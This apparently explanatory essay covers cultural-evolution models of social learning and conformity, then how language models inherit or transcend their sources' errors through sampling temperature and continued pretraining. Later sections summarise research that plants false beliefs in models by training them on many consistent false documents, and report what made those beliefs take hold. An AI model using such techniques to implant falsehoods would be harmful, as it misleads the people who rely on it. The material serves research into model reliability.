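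The first copiers have only individual learners to imitate. They are right 90% of the time and earn 0.95, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may date from before an earlier change. If a steady share x of the population copies, copiers are right, on average over time, with probability

0.9(1 − x)/(1 − 0.9x)

| Share who copy | Copiers who are right | Copiers earn | Population earns | Population that is right |
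|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 90% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 50% | 82% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 80% | 64% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 71% |
| 93% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 44% |

Copying stops spreading when 93% of the population copies, because copiers and individual learners then have the same payoff, 0.7. The average payoff was higher when fewer people copied, but copying kept spreading because copiers still did better than individual learners. The average ends up back at 0.7, the same as before anyone copied, while accuracy has fallen from 100% to 44%. The average payoff does not reflect this loss of accuracy because the effort saved on individual learning exactly offsets the harm from the extra mistakes.

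*Model 18*, another chapter of the online tutorial on simulating cultural change, runs a version of Rogers' model with 10,000 individuals. Individual learners are right half the time and have an average fitness of 1.3. Copiers come to make up about 80% of the population, but average fitness still fluctuates around 1.3 and is often below it. The paradox disappears if the environment never changes, because copiers then almost completely replace individual learners and average fitness rises above 1.3.

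In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) propose a solution. Their critical social learners copy first, and learn for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the example above, these learners copy the right behaviour in nine generations out of ten and get a payoff of 1. In the tenth, they all notice the failure and learn individually, which reduces their payoff by 0.3 to 0.7. The average payoff is 0.97, and everyone ends up with the right behaviour in every generation. If checking reduced the payoff by 0.1 each time, the average would still be 0.87.

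Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. Once it is common, neither replaces it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

Critical social learning works only if people can tell that a copied behaviour has failed. In Henrich and Boyd's examples, someone who touches the radiator cap of an overheated engine learns at once that it was a mistake, but someone who develops skin cancer 20 or 30 years after spending too long in the sun would find it extremely hard to learn the connection from experience. Pretraining gives a language model no immediate sign that it has copied a mistake, because its loss does not depend on whether a document is right.

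### Conformity as a barrier to new ideas

Conformity suppresses rare discoveries as readily as rare mistakes. If 10% of people hold a new and true idea, a learner who samples three people and copies the majority adopts it with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The idea therefore falls to 2.8% after one generation and about 0.2% after two, whereas unbiased copying would keep it at 10%. For a model that matched its corpus, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 would have a stronger effect than one generation of conformity, reducing a 10% answer to 1.2% of outputs.

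Individual learning can overcome this barrier if it is common enough. Suppose a fixed share of each generation discovers the new idea independently and everyone else follows the majority-of-three rule. An idea that nobody holds at first takes over only if that share is larger than one in nine. If the share is one in ten, the idea gets stuck at a sixth of the population and would spread further only if something else lifted it above a third. With unbiased copying and the same share of discoverers, more than half of the population holds the idea after seven generations, and eventually everyone does.

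Conformity could explain why feathered arrows have not spread to coastal New Guinea, even though feathers make arrows fly better and people there have probably seen them for centuries. Henrich and Boyd use this example to argue against another explanation of cultural differences and do not test whether conformity was the cause.

In *Critical Points in Current Theory of Conformist Social Learning*, Eriksson, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007) argue that the standard models make conformity look better than it is. Those models assume, for example, that everyone knows all the available variants, although most people have never come across a recent invention. In two models without such assumptions, populations that copied at random developed faster and gained more from their culture than populations that copied the most common variant. Random copying also displaced conformity in genetic evolution, unless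 culture changed very slowly, in which case the two usually coexisted. The ability to judge which variants were better mattered more than either way of copying.

Conformity looks more useful when learners can also see how well each variant works. In *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, Hong models learners who weigh both popularity and payoff. One variant is always better on average, but learners see its payoff with some error. Suppose a new variant pays 2 and an old one pays 1. A learner observes ten people, gives each variant one point for every person who has it and one for every unit of its payoff, and adopts a variant with probability equal to its share of the points. If one person in ten has the new variant, the learner adopts it with probability 3/13, or 0.23, so it spreads. If eight in ten have it, the probability is 10/13, or 0.77, so it declines slightly.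 Without conformity, the better variant therefore settles at about two-thirds of the population.

Hong adds conformity by moving up to one point from the rarer variant to the more common one. If a full point moves, the two probabilities become 0.15 and 0.85. The new variant spreads more slowly while it is rare, but once it is common, it can continue towards 100%. Hong concludes that an intermediate level of conformity may be best, because it keeps out inferior variants while letting superior ones take over. This is compatible with Eriksson and colleagues' emphasis on judgement, since popularity alone cannot favour the better variant while it is rare.

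A population can also come to agree because people improve on one another's work. In *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024), programmers entered strategies in a computer tournament that let individuals either learn new behaviours or refine existing ones. Refined behaviours brought greater rewards as individuals converged on a few successful ones. Their agreement reflects accumulated effort, and someone who copied the common behaviour would benefit from that effort.

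### Do people conform?

Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested several of these predictions in the laboratory. They recruited 101 people, mostly students at the University of British Columbia, and analysed data from the 74 who passed two attention checks. In the first experiment, participants saw between two and six lines for three seconds and picked the longest. They then saw the real choices of the others in their group of 5 to 11 and answered again, and could earn money only from this second answer.

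The number of options had a large effect, as Nakahashi and colleagues had predicted:

| | Two lines | Four lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed after seeing others' choices | just over 10% | over 25% | almost 30% |
| Support at which an option had a 50% chance of adoption | 75% | 50% | 35% |

Muthukrishna and colleagues estimate that 97% of participants in this experiment had a conformist bias, measured by how steeply the chance of choosing an option rose with its popularity. Conformist copying is usually defined as adopting the majority's choice with a probability greater than the majority's share, and by that definition the result depends on the number of lines. Participants who saw 80% of others choose another line had a 59% chance of switching to it when there were two lines and a 99.95% chance when there were six. The researchers suspect that participants also gave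 weight to their own first judgement.

In a second experiment, Muthukrishna and colleagues always used two lines and replaced up to 40% of the other participants' answers with random ones. They expected conformity to grow stronger as these errors became more common, because following a large majority should filter them out. Instead, conformity stayed roughly constant up to 30% random answers and was weaker at 40%. Larger rewards had no clear effect on conformity. People with higher IQ scores changed their answers less often, but conformity was strongest among those with the lowest and highest scores.

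Other researchers doubt that a general conformist bias exists. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2007 and found no strong support for one. Their own study suggested that people use different strategies in different situations. Two experiments, by Coultas in 2004 and by Eriksson and Coultas in 2009, also found no conformist bias. Muthukrishna and colleagues reply that the experimenters in those two cases did not reward correct answers and assumed participants had no prior preference between the options.

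The usual evidence for conformity may have other causes. Researchers often look for an S-shaped curve, in which people adopt common behaviours at rates above their frequency in the population and rare ones at rates below it. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) simulated populations of 100 individuals and found that such a curve fitted the results better than a straight line in two cases without any conformist bias. In one case, everyone copied at random from the same five individuals. A small group tends to be more uniform than the whole population, so a behaviour that is common overall is often even more common among the five. In the other case, individuals preferred one behaviour.

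Acerbi and colleagues accept that some experiments show real conformity in people, but point out that participants in those experiments saw everyone's choices at once on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people have to observe and remember others' choices over time, and they usually have other information to use. Even in experiments, children do not copy the majority when a smaller group appears to know more.

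## Can a model be more accurate than every source it learned from?

A model that imitates many fallible sources can be more accurate than the best of them if the sources make different mistakes and the model samples at a low temperature. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this effect, which they call transcendence, under simple assumptions and demonstrated it with chess. It amounts to the majority vote in the jury theorem, with low-temperature sampling replacing the vote count.

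### Why low temperature matters

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, several sources answer the same kinds of question, and a randomly chosen source writes each training example. Each answer gets a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer to a factual question and 0 for a wrong one. A model achieves transcendence if its average reward on a set of test questions is higher than that of the best single source. Because the average covers all the questions, a model can achieve transcendence without beating the best specialist in any field.

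A model that matches its corpus cannot be more accurate than every source when sampled at temperature 1, because it is only as accurate as its average source. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature makes the model more accurate than every source (transcendence) exactly when the most common answers to the questions score higher on average than the best source does.

A model can be more accurate than its source even if it learned from only one. Suppose a source picks one of ten possible answers at random 90% of the time and gives the right answer otherwise. It gives the right answer with probability 0.19 and each wrong answer with probability 0.09, so a model that has learned these frequencies is always right near T = 0. This works for any source that doesn't guess every time, as long as each guess is made afresh. Arithmetic slips are roughly like that. But someone who misremembers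 a bridge's opening year will write the same wrong year every time, and a model that learned from them will repeat it at low temperature.

Zhang and colleagues' proof for several sources assumes that each knows one field perfectly and guesses at random in the others. With five sources, five equal fields and ten possible answers, each source is right on 28% of questions. On any given question, the right answer has a claim frequency of 0.28 and each wrong one has 0.08. The model is right 28% of the time at T = 1, 58% at T = 0.5 and 100% near T = 0. This gain in accuracy depends on the random guessing. If the four sources who don't know the answer all gave the same wrong one, its claim frequency would be 0.80, and near T = 0 the model would be wrong on every question.

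### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games from lichess.org, a chess site whose database for January to October 2023 contains about a billion games. Each model learned only from players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. An average player has a rating of about 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of the moves, without being given the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

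At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their ceilings only at low temperatures. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed it at any temperature.

In the blog post *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) explain the successes by imagining a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Each player blunders once or twice a game, but most of them rarely blunder at the same time. The measurements fit this explanation. In positions from 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, mainly through large improvements in a few positions.

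To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves were most varied in the games with the lowest rating ceiling and least varied in those with the highest. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers did not vary the diversity of moves while keeping the players' strength fixed. A limit on what such small models can learn could also have stopped all three at about the same level. Zhang and Malach point to Maia 1 as evidence against such a limit, because this earlier model has a different design, learned from players rated 1100 to 1200, and also plays at about 1500. In either design, majority voting would not remove mistakes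 that most weak players share.

Zhang and colleagues claim only to have shown that a model can remove errors, not that it can discover solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Invented facts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with factual statements. They took a network of real facts and replaced the people, places and other entities with invented ones, so that no model could have seen the facts before. The resulting network contained about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert believed a fixed share of the facts and a false version of each of the rest, such as one with the wrong country for a person's birthplace. The experts wrote short paragraphs from their beliefs, and the researchers further trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs. They then had the model complete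 statements of the facts.

When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% correctly under greedy decoding (T = 0). At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 split among different wrong answers, so the truth had a plurality. Each expert's false beliefs were fixed, so only paragraphs from other experts could correct them.

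The result depends on the experts' errors being random and independent. A simulated expert who is wrong about a birthplace is as likely to name one invented country as another, but real people who are unsure may name a well-known place. Abreu and colleagues say that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is not always reliable.

### Sources that write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues call their second route to transcendence skill selection. It can work even when most people are wrong, as long as those who know a subject write more about it than those who don't. For example, a lawyer is more likely than a doctor to comment on a question of law.

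Suppose that a lawyer answers legal questions correctly 90% of the time and medical questions 5% of the time, and that a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of legal and medical questions, each is right 47.5% of the time. Suppose each question also has one popular wrong answer, which both give whenever they are wrong. If they write equally about both fields, the right answer has a claim frequency of 0.475, and a model near T = 0 never gives it. If each instead writes 80% of the text about their own field, the claim frequency rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. The model is then right 73% of the time at T = 1, more often than either the lawyer or the doctor, and always right near T = 0.

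For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both at T = 1. Averaged over the test questions, the expert who is more likely to have written about a question must also tend to be the better one on it. In symbols, let r be each expert's expected reward on a question and g the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. The average of

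(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

must be positive. The proof adds two requirements. Beating expert a requires the average of g_b(r_b − r_a) to be positive, and beating expert b requires the same of g_a(r_a − r_b). The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one expert is right 90% of the time on everything, the other is right 50% of the time, and the better one writes 80% of the text, the condition holds, yet the model is right only 82% of the time.

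To test this route, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 fields and made each expert more knowledgeable in some fields than in others. A setting α controlled how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. At α = 0 an expert was equally likely to write about any fact, and at α = 1 the probability of writing about a fact equalled the expert's accuracy in its field. The researchers varied α from 0.8 to 1, with experts who were right about 1% or 10% of all facts. Accuracy rose steadily with α, and with enough experts it approached 100% at both levels of knowledge.

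The wrong beliefs in this experiment were still random substitutions, as far as the description shows, so scattered errors probably contributed to the result. If the experts shared a misconception, they would have to be much stricter about not writing on facts they don't know. Suppose each expert knows 1% of the facts perfectly and nothing about the rest. By the formula for α, experts always write about a fact they know, and write about one they don't know with probability 1 − α. If everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, the truth is the more common answer only when α exceeds about 0.99. With experts who know 10% of the facts, the threshold is about 0.89.

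How well real text meets this condition surely depends on the subject. Few untrained people write about the structure of a particular protein, but many write about diets, crime and history. People who write a lot also don't necessarily know a lot, as the small group of very active Twitter users who shared extremist links showed. Abreu and colleagues did not measure how strictly writers of real training text keep to what they know.

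### Combining facts from different sources

Third, a model can combine facts from different sources into an answer that none of them gave. One simulated expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know which award that writer won. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on both kinds of fact and on 80,000 examples of combined facts from within a single expert's field. It correctly answered 34% of questions that required combining facts from different fields, compared with 20% for a method based on simple word associations. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could first write down the intermediate fact, which in this example is the writer's name.

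The experts in this experiment wrote only true statements, so the results show that a model can join facts from separate sources, but not how often it would join false ones. The researchers attribute this ability to a preference for simple solutions. Given enough combined examples, storing the individual facts and a way to link them takes less memory than storing every combination.

### Tests on natural text and larger models

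Zhang and colleagues also tested several pretrained models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the answers. But this was not a direct test of transcendence, because the models were given each passage with its question and nobody knew how accurate the sources of their training text were.

Research from 2026 leaves the same gap, although it shows more clearly when low temperature helps. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) compares ordinary sampling with sampling at T = 0.25 on competition mathematics (MATH500) and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond). "Base" marks a pretrained model, and "Instruct" marks one trained further to follow instructions.

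| Model | Mathematics, ordinary sampling | Mathematics, T = 0.25 | Science, ordinary sampling | Science, T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 39.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 75.4% | 35.9% | 35.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 38.9% | 41.7% | 29.1% | 29.4% |

The large gain in the first row suggests that the pretrained model's mistakes in mathematics are scattered. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise, from 50% to 70%, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gain was only 0.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and zero for a model trained with rewards for correct answers. Further training may already have concentrated those models' answers so much that a low temperature has little effect. On the science questions, the pretrained model scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing before sharpening,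 and Talwar and colleagues conclude that sharpening helps only if the model's probabilities already favour good answers.

Low temperature is also an imperfect vote on longer answers, because it sharpens one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In an example from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, a text has two tokens, each either a or b. The first is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second is a with probability 0.9, but after b, both tokens are equally likely. At T = 0.5, 31% of texts start with b. If each whole text's probability were squared and rescaled instead, only 21% would, because each text that starts with b has a probability of only 0.2. Sharpening whole answers favors short ones, because shorter texts tend to be more probable. When Talwar and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen model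 to sharpen this way, its answers became too short to be useful.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) tested the assumptions about sources more directly in *REALM*. They trained small language models on multiple-choice questions labelled by three simulated people, who were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. Each question was labelled by only one of them, so about 37% of all labels were right. With four options and errors spread evenly, each wrong option received about 21% of the labels, and the largest model answered 61% of test questions correctly, compared with 72% after training on correct labels. With two options, all the errors fell on the single wrong option, and the largest model answered 26% correctly, compared with 78% after training on correct labels. The labellers were equally unreliable in both cases, but the right answer had a plurality only when there were four options.

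Similar problems arose with real labellers. Ghiasvand and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, keeping only the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers. A mid-sized model trained on all their labels was right 85% of the time, and training it on the majority label for each comment instead made almost no difference. A method that estimated each worker's reliability during training reached 93.5%. The model still did not transcend its sources, because the best workers agreed with the reference answers every time. The method also requires a record of which worker gave each label, and much of the text on the web has no reliable record of its origin.

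## What does training do with an error that many sources share?

Sampling at a low temperature removes scattered mistakes but not a shared error. In controlled experiments, models trained from scratch assign a consistent false rule a probability that roughly matches how often the training data states it, and the rule's being false does not lower that probability. Models that already give the right answer keep giving it for longer, but they also mostly switch once the false answer dominates the text in a later round of training.

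### Random errors and a consistent false rule

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on solved mathematics problems, such as simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as ending with 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. In both versions, a model that only matched frequencies would assign half the probability to the right solutions.

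Checking whether a model gives the right solution a higher probability than a wrong one can suggest a preference for truth where none exists, because the check favours the right solution whenever the wrong ones vary. Suppose the corpus gives the right solution to a problem half the time and otherwise gives one of eight wrong solutions, all equally likely, and the model can't predict which. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.0625. The right solution would then have 89% of the combined probability in a comparison with any single wrong one, even though the model has no preference for truth.

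Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced, and compares the right solution with that total. On this measure, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there are. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0%. Compared with only the wrong solution that appeared in the corpus, the right one would have scored 77.6%, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of comparisons. Measured by distance above 50%, these two simpler measures exaggerate the preference for truth three to four times.

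A consistent false rule gives only one wrong solution per problem, so this distortion does not arise. Across four model sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, the right solutions received 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability. They fell short of 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. In a second corpus, each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. The largest model then assigned the right solutions 59.4% of the probability against random errors and 50.1% against the consistent rule.

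The advantage over random errors is modest, and in the first corpus it appeared only in the largest model. The three smaller models gave the right solutions 19%, 32% and 44% of the probability. A model that can't do the arithmetic also scores low, so these figures don't show that the smaller models preferred errors. In a control experiment without false solutions, the smallest model still gave the right answers only 64% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

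The two kinds of error differ more in their effect on what the models write. At T = 0, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the consistent rule. Neither group solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. On the other three types (differentiation, factoring and solving equations), they averaged about 70% and 47%. The right answer was still the most common one with random errors, but the consistent error left roughly even odds between the right answer and the wrong one.

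Krestnikov also tested models on natural text by replacing names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each detail always got the same replacement, the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. Random replacements produced too many possible false paragraphs to add up their probabilities, so those results don't show whether the models prefer the truth.

### Predictable errors

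Krestnikov began with the idea that a model favors whichever set of answers it can store more compactly. Right solutions all follow the same few rules, so they can be stored more compactly than random errors, which follow none. If this were the whole explanation, a more complicated false system should lose more probability to the truth. The first version of the study reported such a trend, and the current version withdraws it. As the number of false rules in the corpus rose from two to ten, the right solution's win rate against a single wrong one rose from 79% to 90%, but its share against all possible wrong solutions fell from 48% to 39%. The extra rules had only divided the errors among more wrong solutions. Krestnikov also withdraws the claims that consistent errors push the truth below an even share and that models of every size favor truth over random errors.

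Krestnikov later tested whether the model could predict the error. He made wrong answers by adding an offset from a fixed list of ten, and varied how the corpus chose the offset. In the easiest case, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, so all problems where that number ended in 3, for example, had the same one. In harder cases, the offset depended on two or three last digits. None of the models could learn a rule that used all the numbers, and that rule also drew on a wider range of wrong answers than the list of ten. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but Krestnikov ran the two- and three-digit cases only on the two smallest.

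| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Probability on the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a rule that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 47.6–48.8% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 48.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.3–50.7% |

The model shifted some probability to the truth from errors it could not predict, even those produced by a rule, but none from errors it could predict. In a corpus, a false belief that is regular enough for a model to predict therefore gains nothing from also being simple. Conspiracy theories and obsolete scientific doctrines are often that regular, but typing mistakes are not.

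The 43–45% in the easiest case is harder to interpret because it could mean that the models moved towards the false system, or only that they became less sure of the right answer. In a 474-million-parameter model, the right answer still had about 65% of the probability shared between it and the wrong answer that the last digit pointed to. A model that had fully learned the pattern would have split that probability evenly, so the learning was incomplete. The corpora with random and with predictable errors also contained different problems, which may not have been equally hard.

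A separate set of experiments produced a conflicting result. Models at every size from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters assigned more probability to the right answer than to the answer from a single false rule built in a different way. The right answer received 62.6% of the probability in the smallest model and 55.6% in the largest. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result and leaves open which properties of a rule decide the outcome. The cause of the small preference for truth over random errors also has not been established, because the experiments never measured compression directly.

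A model can also learn to recognise truthful passages, but this doesn't necessarily make it favour the truth when the errors are consistent. The false statements in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* are random. If instead 60% of passages were truthful and the other 40% all gave the same false answer, telling the two kinds apart would lower a model's minimum loss from 0.673 to zero. To reach zero, the model would have to predict the false answer in the false passages as confidently as the true answer in the truthful ones. It would gain nothing by favouring the truth when a question came without any cue to the kind of passage.

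### When the false answer is more common

When Krestnikov made the consistent false solutions more common than the right ones, the model favored the false ones. This result comes from the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters. Each problem had only one false solution, so the number of possible errors did not inflate the result.

| False solutions in the corpus | Comparisons in which the model preferred the false solution |
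|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. This figure is not a probability, so the fact that it exceeds the 60% in the corpus does not show conformist copying. A model that matched the corpus exactly would give every false solution a probability of 0.60 and so prefer it in every comparison. The real model preferred it less often because its estimates varied from problem to problem. As the false majority grew, fewer of those variations were large enough to put the right solution ahead.

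Scattered errors have a much weaker effect than shared ones, even when they greatly outnumber right solutions. Krestnikov trained the 86-million-parameter model on four random errors for every right solution. The right solutions received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency matching, and still beat a single wrong solution in 76% of comparisons. Four sources in five were wrong, as in the bottom row of the table, but here the errors differed from one another.

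### Updating a model that already knows the answer

Developers often update a model by continuing pretraining on newer text. The loss then depends only on the new text, which can change how much a false claim counts. Suppose 100 new documents, all with the wrong year, join the 600 right and 400 wrong ones in the bridge example. If developers trained a new model on all 1,100 documents, the correct year would still have a 55% majority. If they trained the existing model further on only the new documents, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the wrong year a probability of 1. The 600 correct documents would matter only because training normally stops well before that point, or because developers mix some of the old text back in.

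By the same arithmetic, updating a model on new text can correct an error that most old documents share. If 100 new documents report the correction, training on everything may leave the model with the error, while updating it on only the new documents can correct it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how strongly repetition influences an already pretrained model. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 simple facts, each paired with a plausible false alternative. For the fastest-running animal, the true answer was the cheetah and the false one was the tiger. The text stated one version or the other in styles such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts, and the researchers varied the share that was false.

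| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Typically, 25% to 35% of answers gave neither the true nor the false version clearly, and that share changed little as the false text increased. The models replaced right answers with false ones rather than becoming more hesitant.

Leaving out the unclear answers brings the results closer to frequency matching. With 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the false version in 8% of answers and the right one in 64%, so 11% of its clear answers were false. With half of the text false, the ranges imply a share between 36% and 51%. Even when all the new text was false, more than a third of all answers did not repeat the false version. Krestnikov's smallest model, which had no prior knowledge, preferred the false solution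 53% of the time when half of the text was false. Prior knowledge may explain the difference, but the two studies used different tasks and measures.

The models also retained the right answer to some extent. A language model processes text in successive layers, and Churina and colleagues estimated which answer each layer favoured. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the strong shift towards false answers appeared mainly in the last dozen of its 36 layers. Copying internal values from an unaffected version of a model into an affected one restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, but worked less well where the false preference was stronger.

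*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides a closer comparison with claim frequency, because some of its training text kept a fixed number of true statements about each country's capital while adding false ones. As the false share of these statements rose from about 18% to 68%, the average preference of a 0.5-billion-parameter model for the false capital over the true one rose from 0.17 to 0.61. Those values are close to the frequencies, but the measure averages over the tokens in each name, so it isn't exactly the probability of an answer.

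In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a gradual change in probability produced a sudden change in answers. As false statements rose from 52% to 68% of the total, the model's average preference for the false capital rose from 0.43 to 0.57, while the share of direct questions on which the false capital scored higher rose from 55% to 100%. The change looks like a collapse when only the most probable answer counts, as in sampling near T = 0. Churina and colleagues found that their models often kept an answer for a long stretch of training and then switched abruptly, and they suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure passes a critical level. Part of that abruptness could come from recording only which answer is more probable.

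Models differ greatly in how strongly they respond to a change in frequency. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) continued the training of several models while changing how often the text linked each of two people to a fact. In all nine runs, the models' preferences shifted toward the person whose link became more frequent, but the average effect was about ten times as large in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. Frequency reliably predicts the direction of the change, but a response curve measured in one model can't be applied to another.

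### Which facts resist?

It is harder to train a model to accept a false claim if the claim contradicts much else that the model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the other experiments, on model-written documents that supported one false claim at a time. Some of the 24 claims they tested were believable, such as a false report about a golfer's career, and others contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

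Slocum and colleagues asked the model direct questions and also checked whether it used each claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged. It mostly did so for the believable claims. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. The claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

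Before the extra training, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to each false claim in multiple-choice questions. That probability explained about 60% of the variation in later success on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of plausibility were a much weaker predictor. A misconception that already has some support in the original corpus should therefore take hold more easily when later text repeats it.

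In an experiment by Churina and colleagues, concrete and frequently mentioned facts shifted more than specialised or time-specific ones, which seems to point the other way. The experiment used only 52 facts, so the pattern could reflect the particular false alternatives they chose. Replacing "cheetah" with "tiger" also conflicts with little else that a model knows, whereas a new law of gravity conflicts with most of physics. Neither study varied how often a model had seen a fact while holding fixed how much else depends on that fact, or vice versa.

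In Slocum and colleagues' results, agreement between documents mattered more than the apparent standing of their sources. Revising poor documents to state the claim clearly and fit the same overall story greatly increased its acceptance. Replacing well-known people and institutions with invented ones, or removing them, made no difference. Replacing technical language with plain language reduced acceptance somewhat. These results fit Krestnikov's finding that random errors incur a small penalty and consistent ones do not. They also suggest a limit to the preference for newspaper-style text that Li and colleagues found, though Li and colleagues' model had to choose between two conflicting versions, whereas nearly all of Slocum and colleagues' new documents on a subject agreed.

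### False answers and the decisions based on them

A model can learn to repeat a false answer without using it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a player has to pick a country's capital from eight cards, each showing a city. The player sees only the model's replies to seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the replies and can correct one mistaken reply. If a model consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France, its replies would lead to the Berlin card every time.

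Eight models trained on false capitals gave the false answer to 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In the game, they chose the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the same amount of true text. Llama-3.1-8B chose the false capital on 99.4% of direct questions but in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% of games after training on true text.

False training still made decisions worse, because many of the new mistakes were choices of cards other than the false one. Gemma-2-9B picked the right card 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training, but it picked the false card only 10.3 percentage points more often. In a game, some replies can fit the true capital and others the false one, and together they may point to a third city.

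A fact could be damaged even when the model answered the direct question correctly. With false statements at about 52% of the total, the smallest model still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. The true name was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one after truthful training, but only 1.16 times as probable after false training. These cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the right card to the false one.

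The gap between a model's answers and its decisions depends on whether it has to state the false fact first. Tian and Rizoiu asked three affected models for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models had to name the capital first, 63 of 231 replies gave the currency or continent of the false city. When they gave only the final answer, just one reply did. One model that named Berlin as the capital of Chile went on to give the euro as its currency, but answered "Chilean peso" when asked for the currency alone. A model that gives only the final answer may not use the capital at all, since it can recall the country's currency directly. Writing out intermediate steps could therefore make a false fact affect more answers, although it also helps models combine true facts.

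The form of the training text probably matters too. Tian and Rizoiu repeated each false capital in five sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of documents that spelled out a claim's consequences, and their models did act on most of the believable claims. When they reduced the variety of documents but not the number, direct answers hardly changed, but the claims had much less influence on related reasoning. So a misconception that people discuss in many settings probably affects decisions more than the capital experiments suggest.

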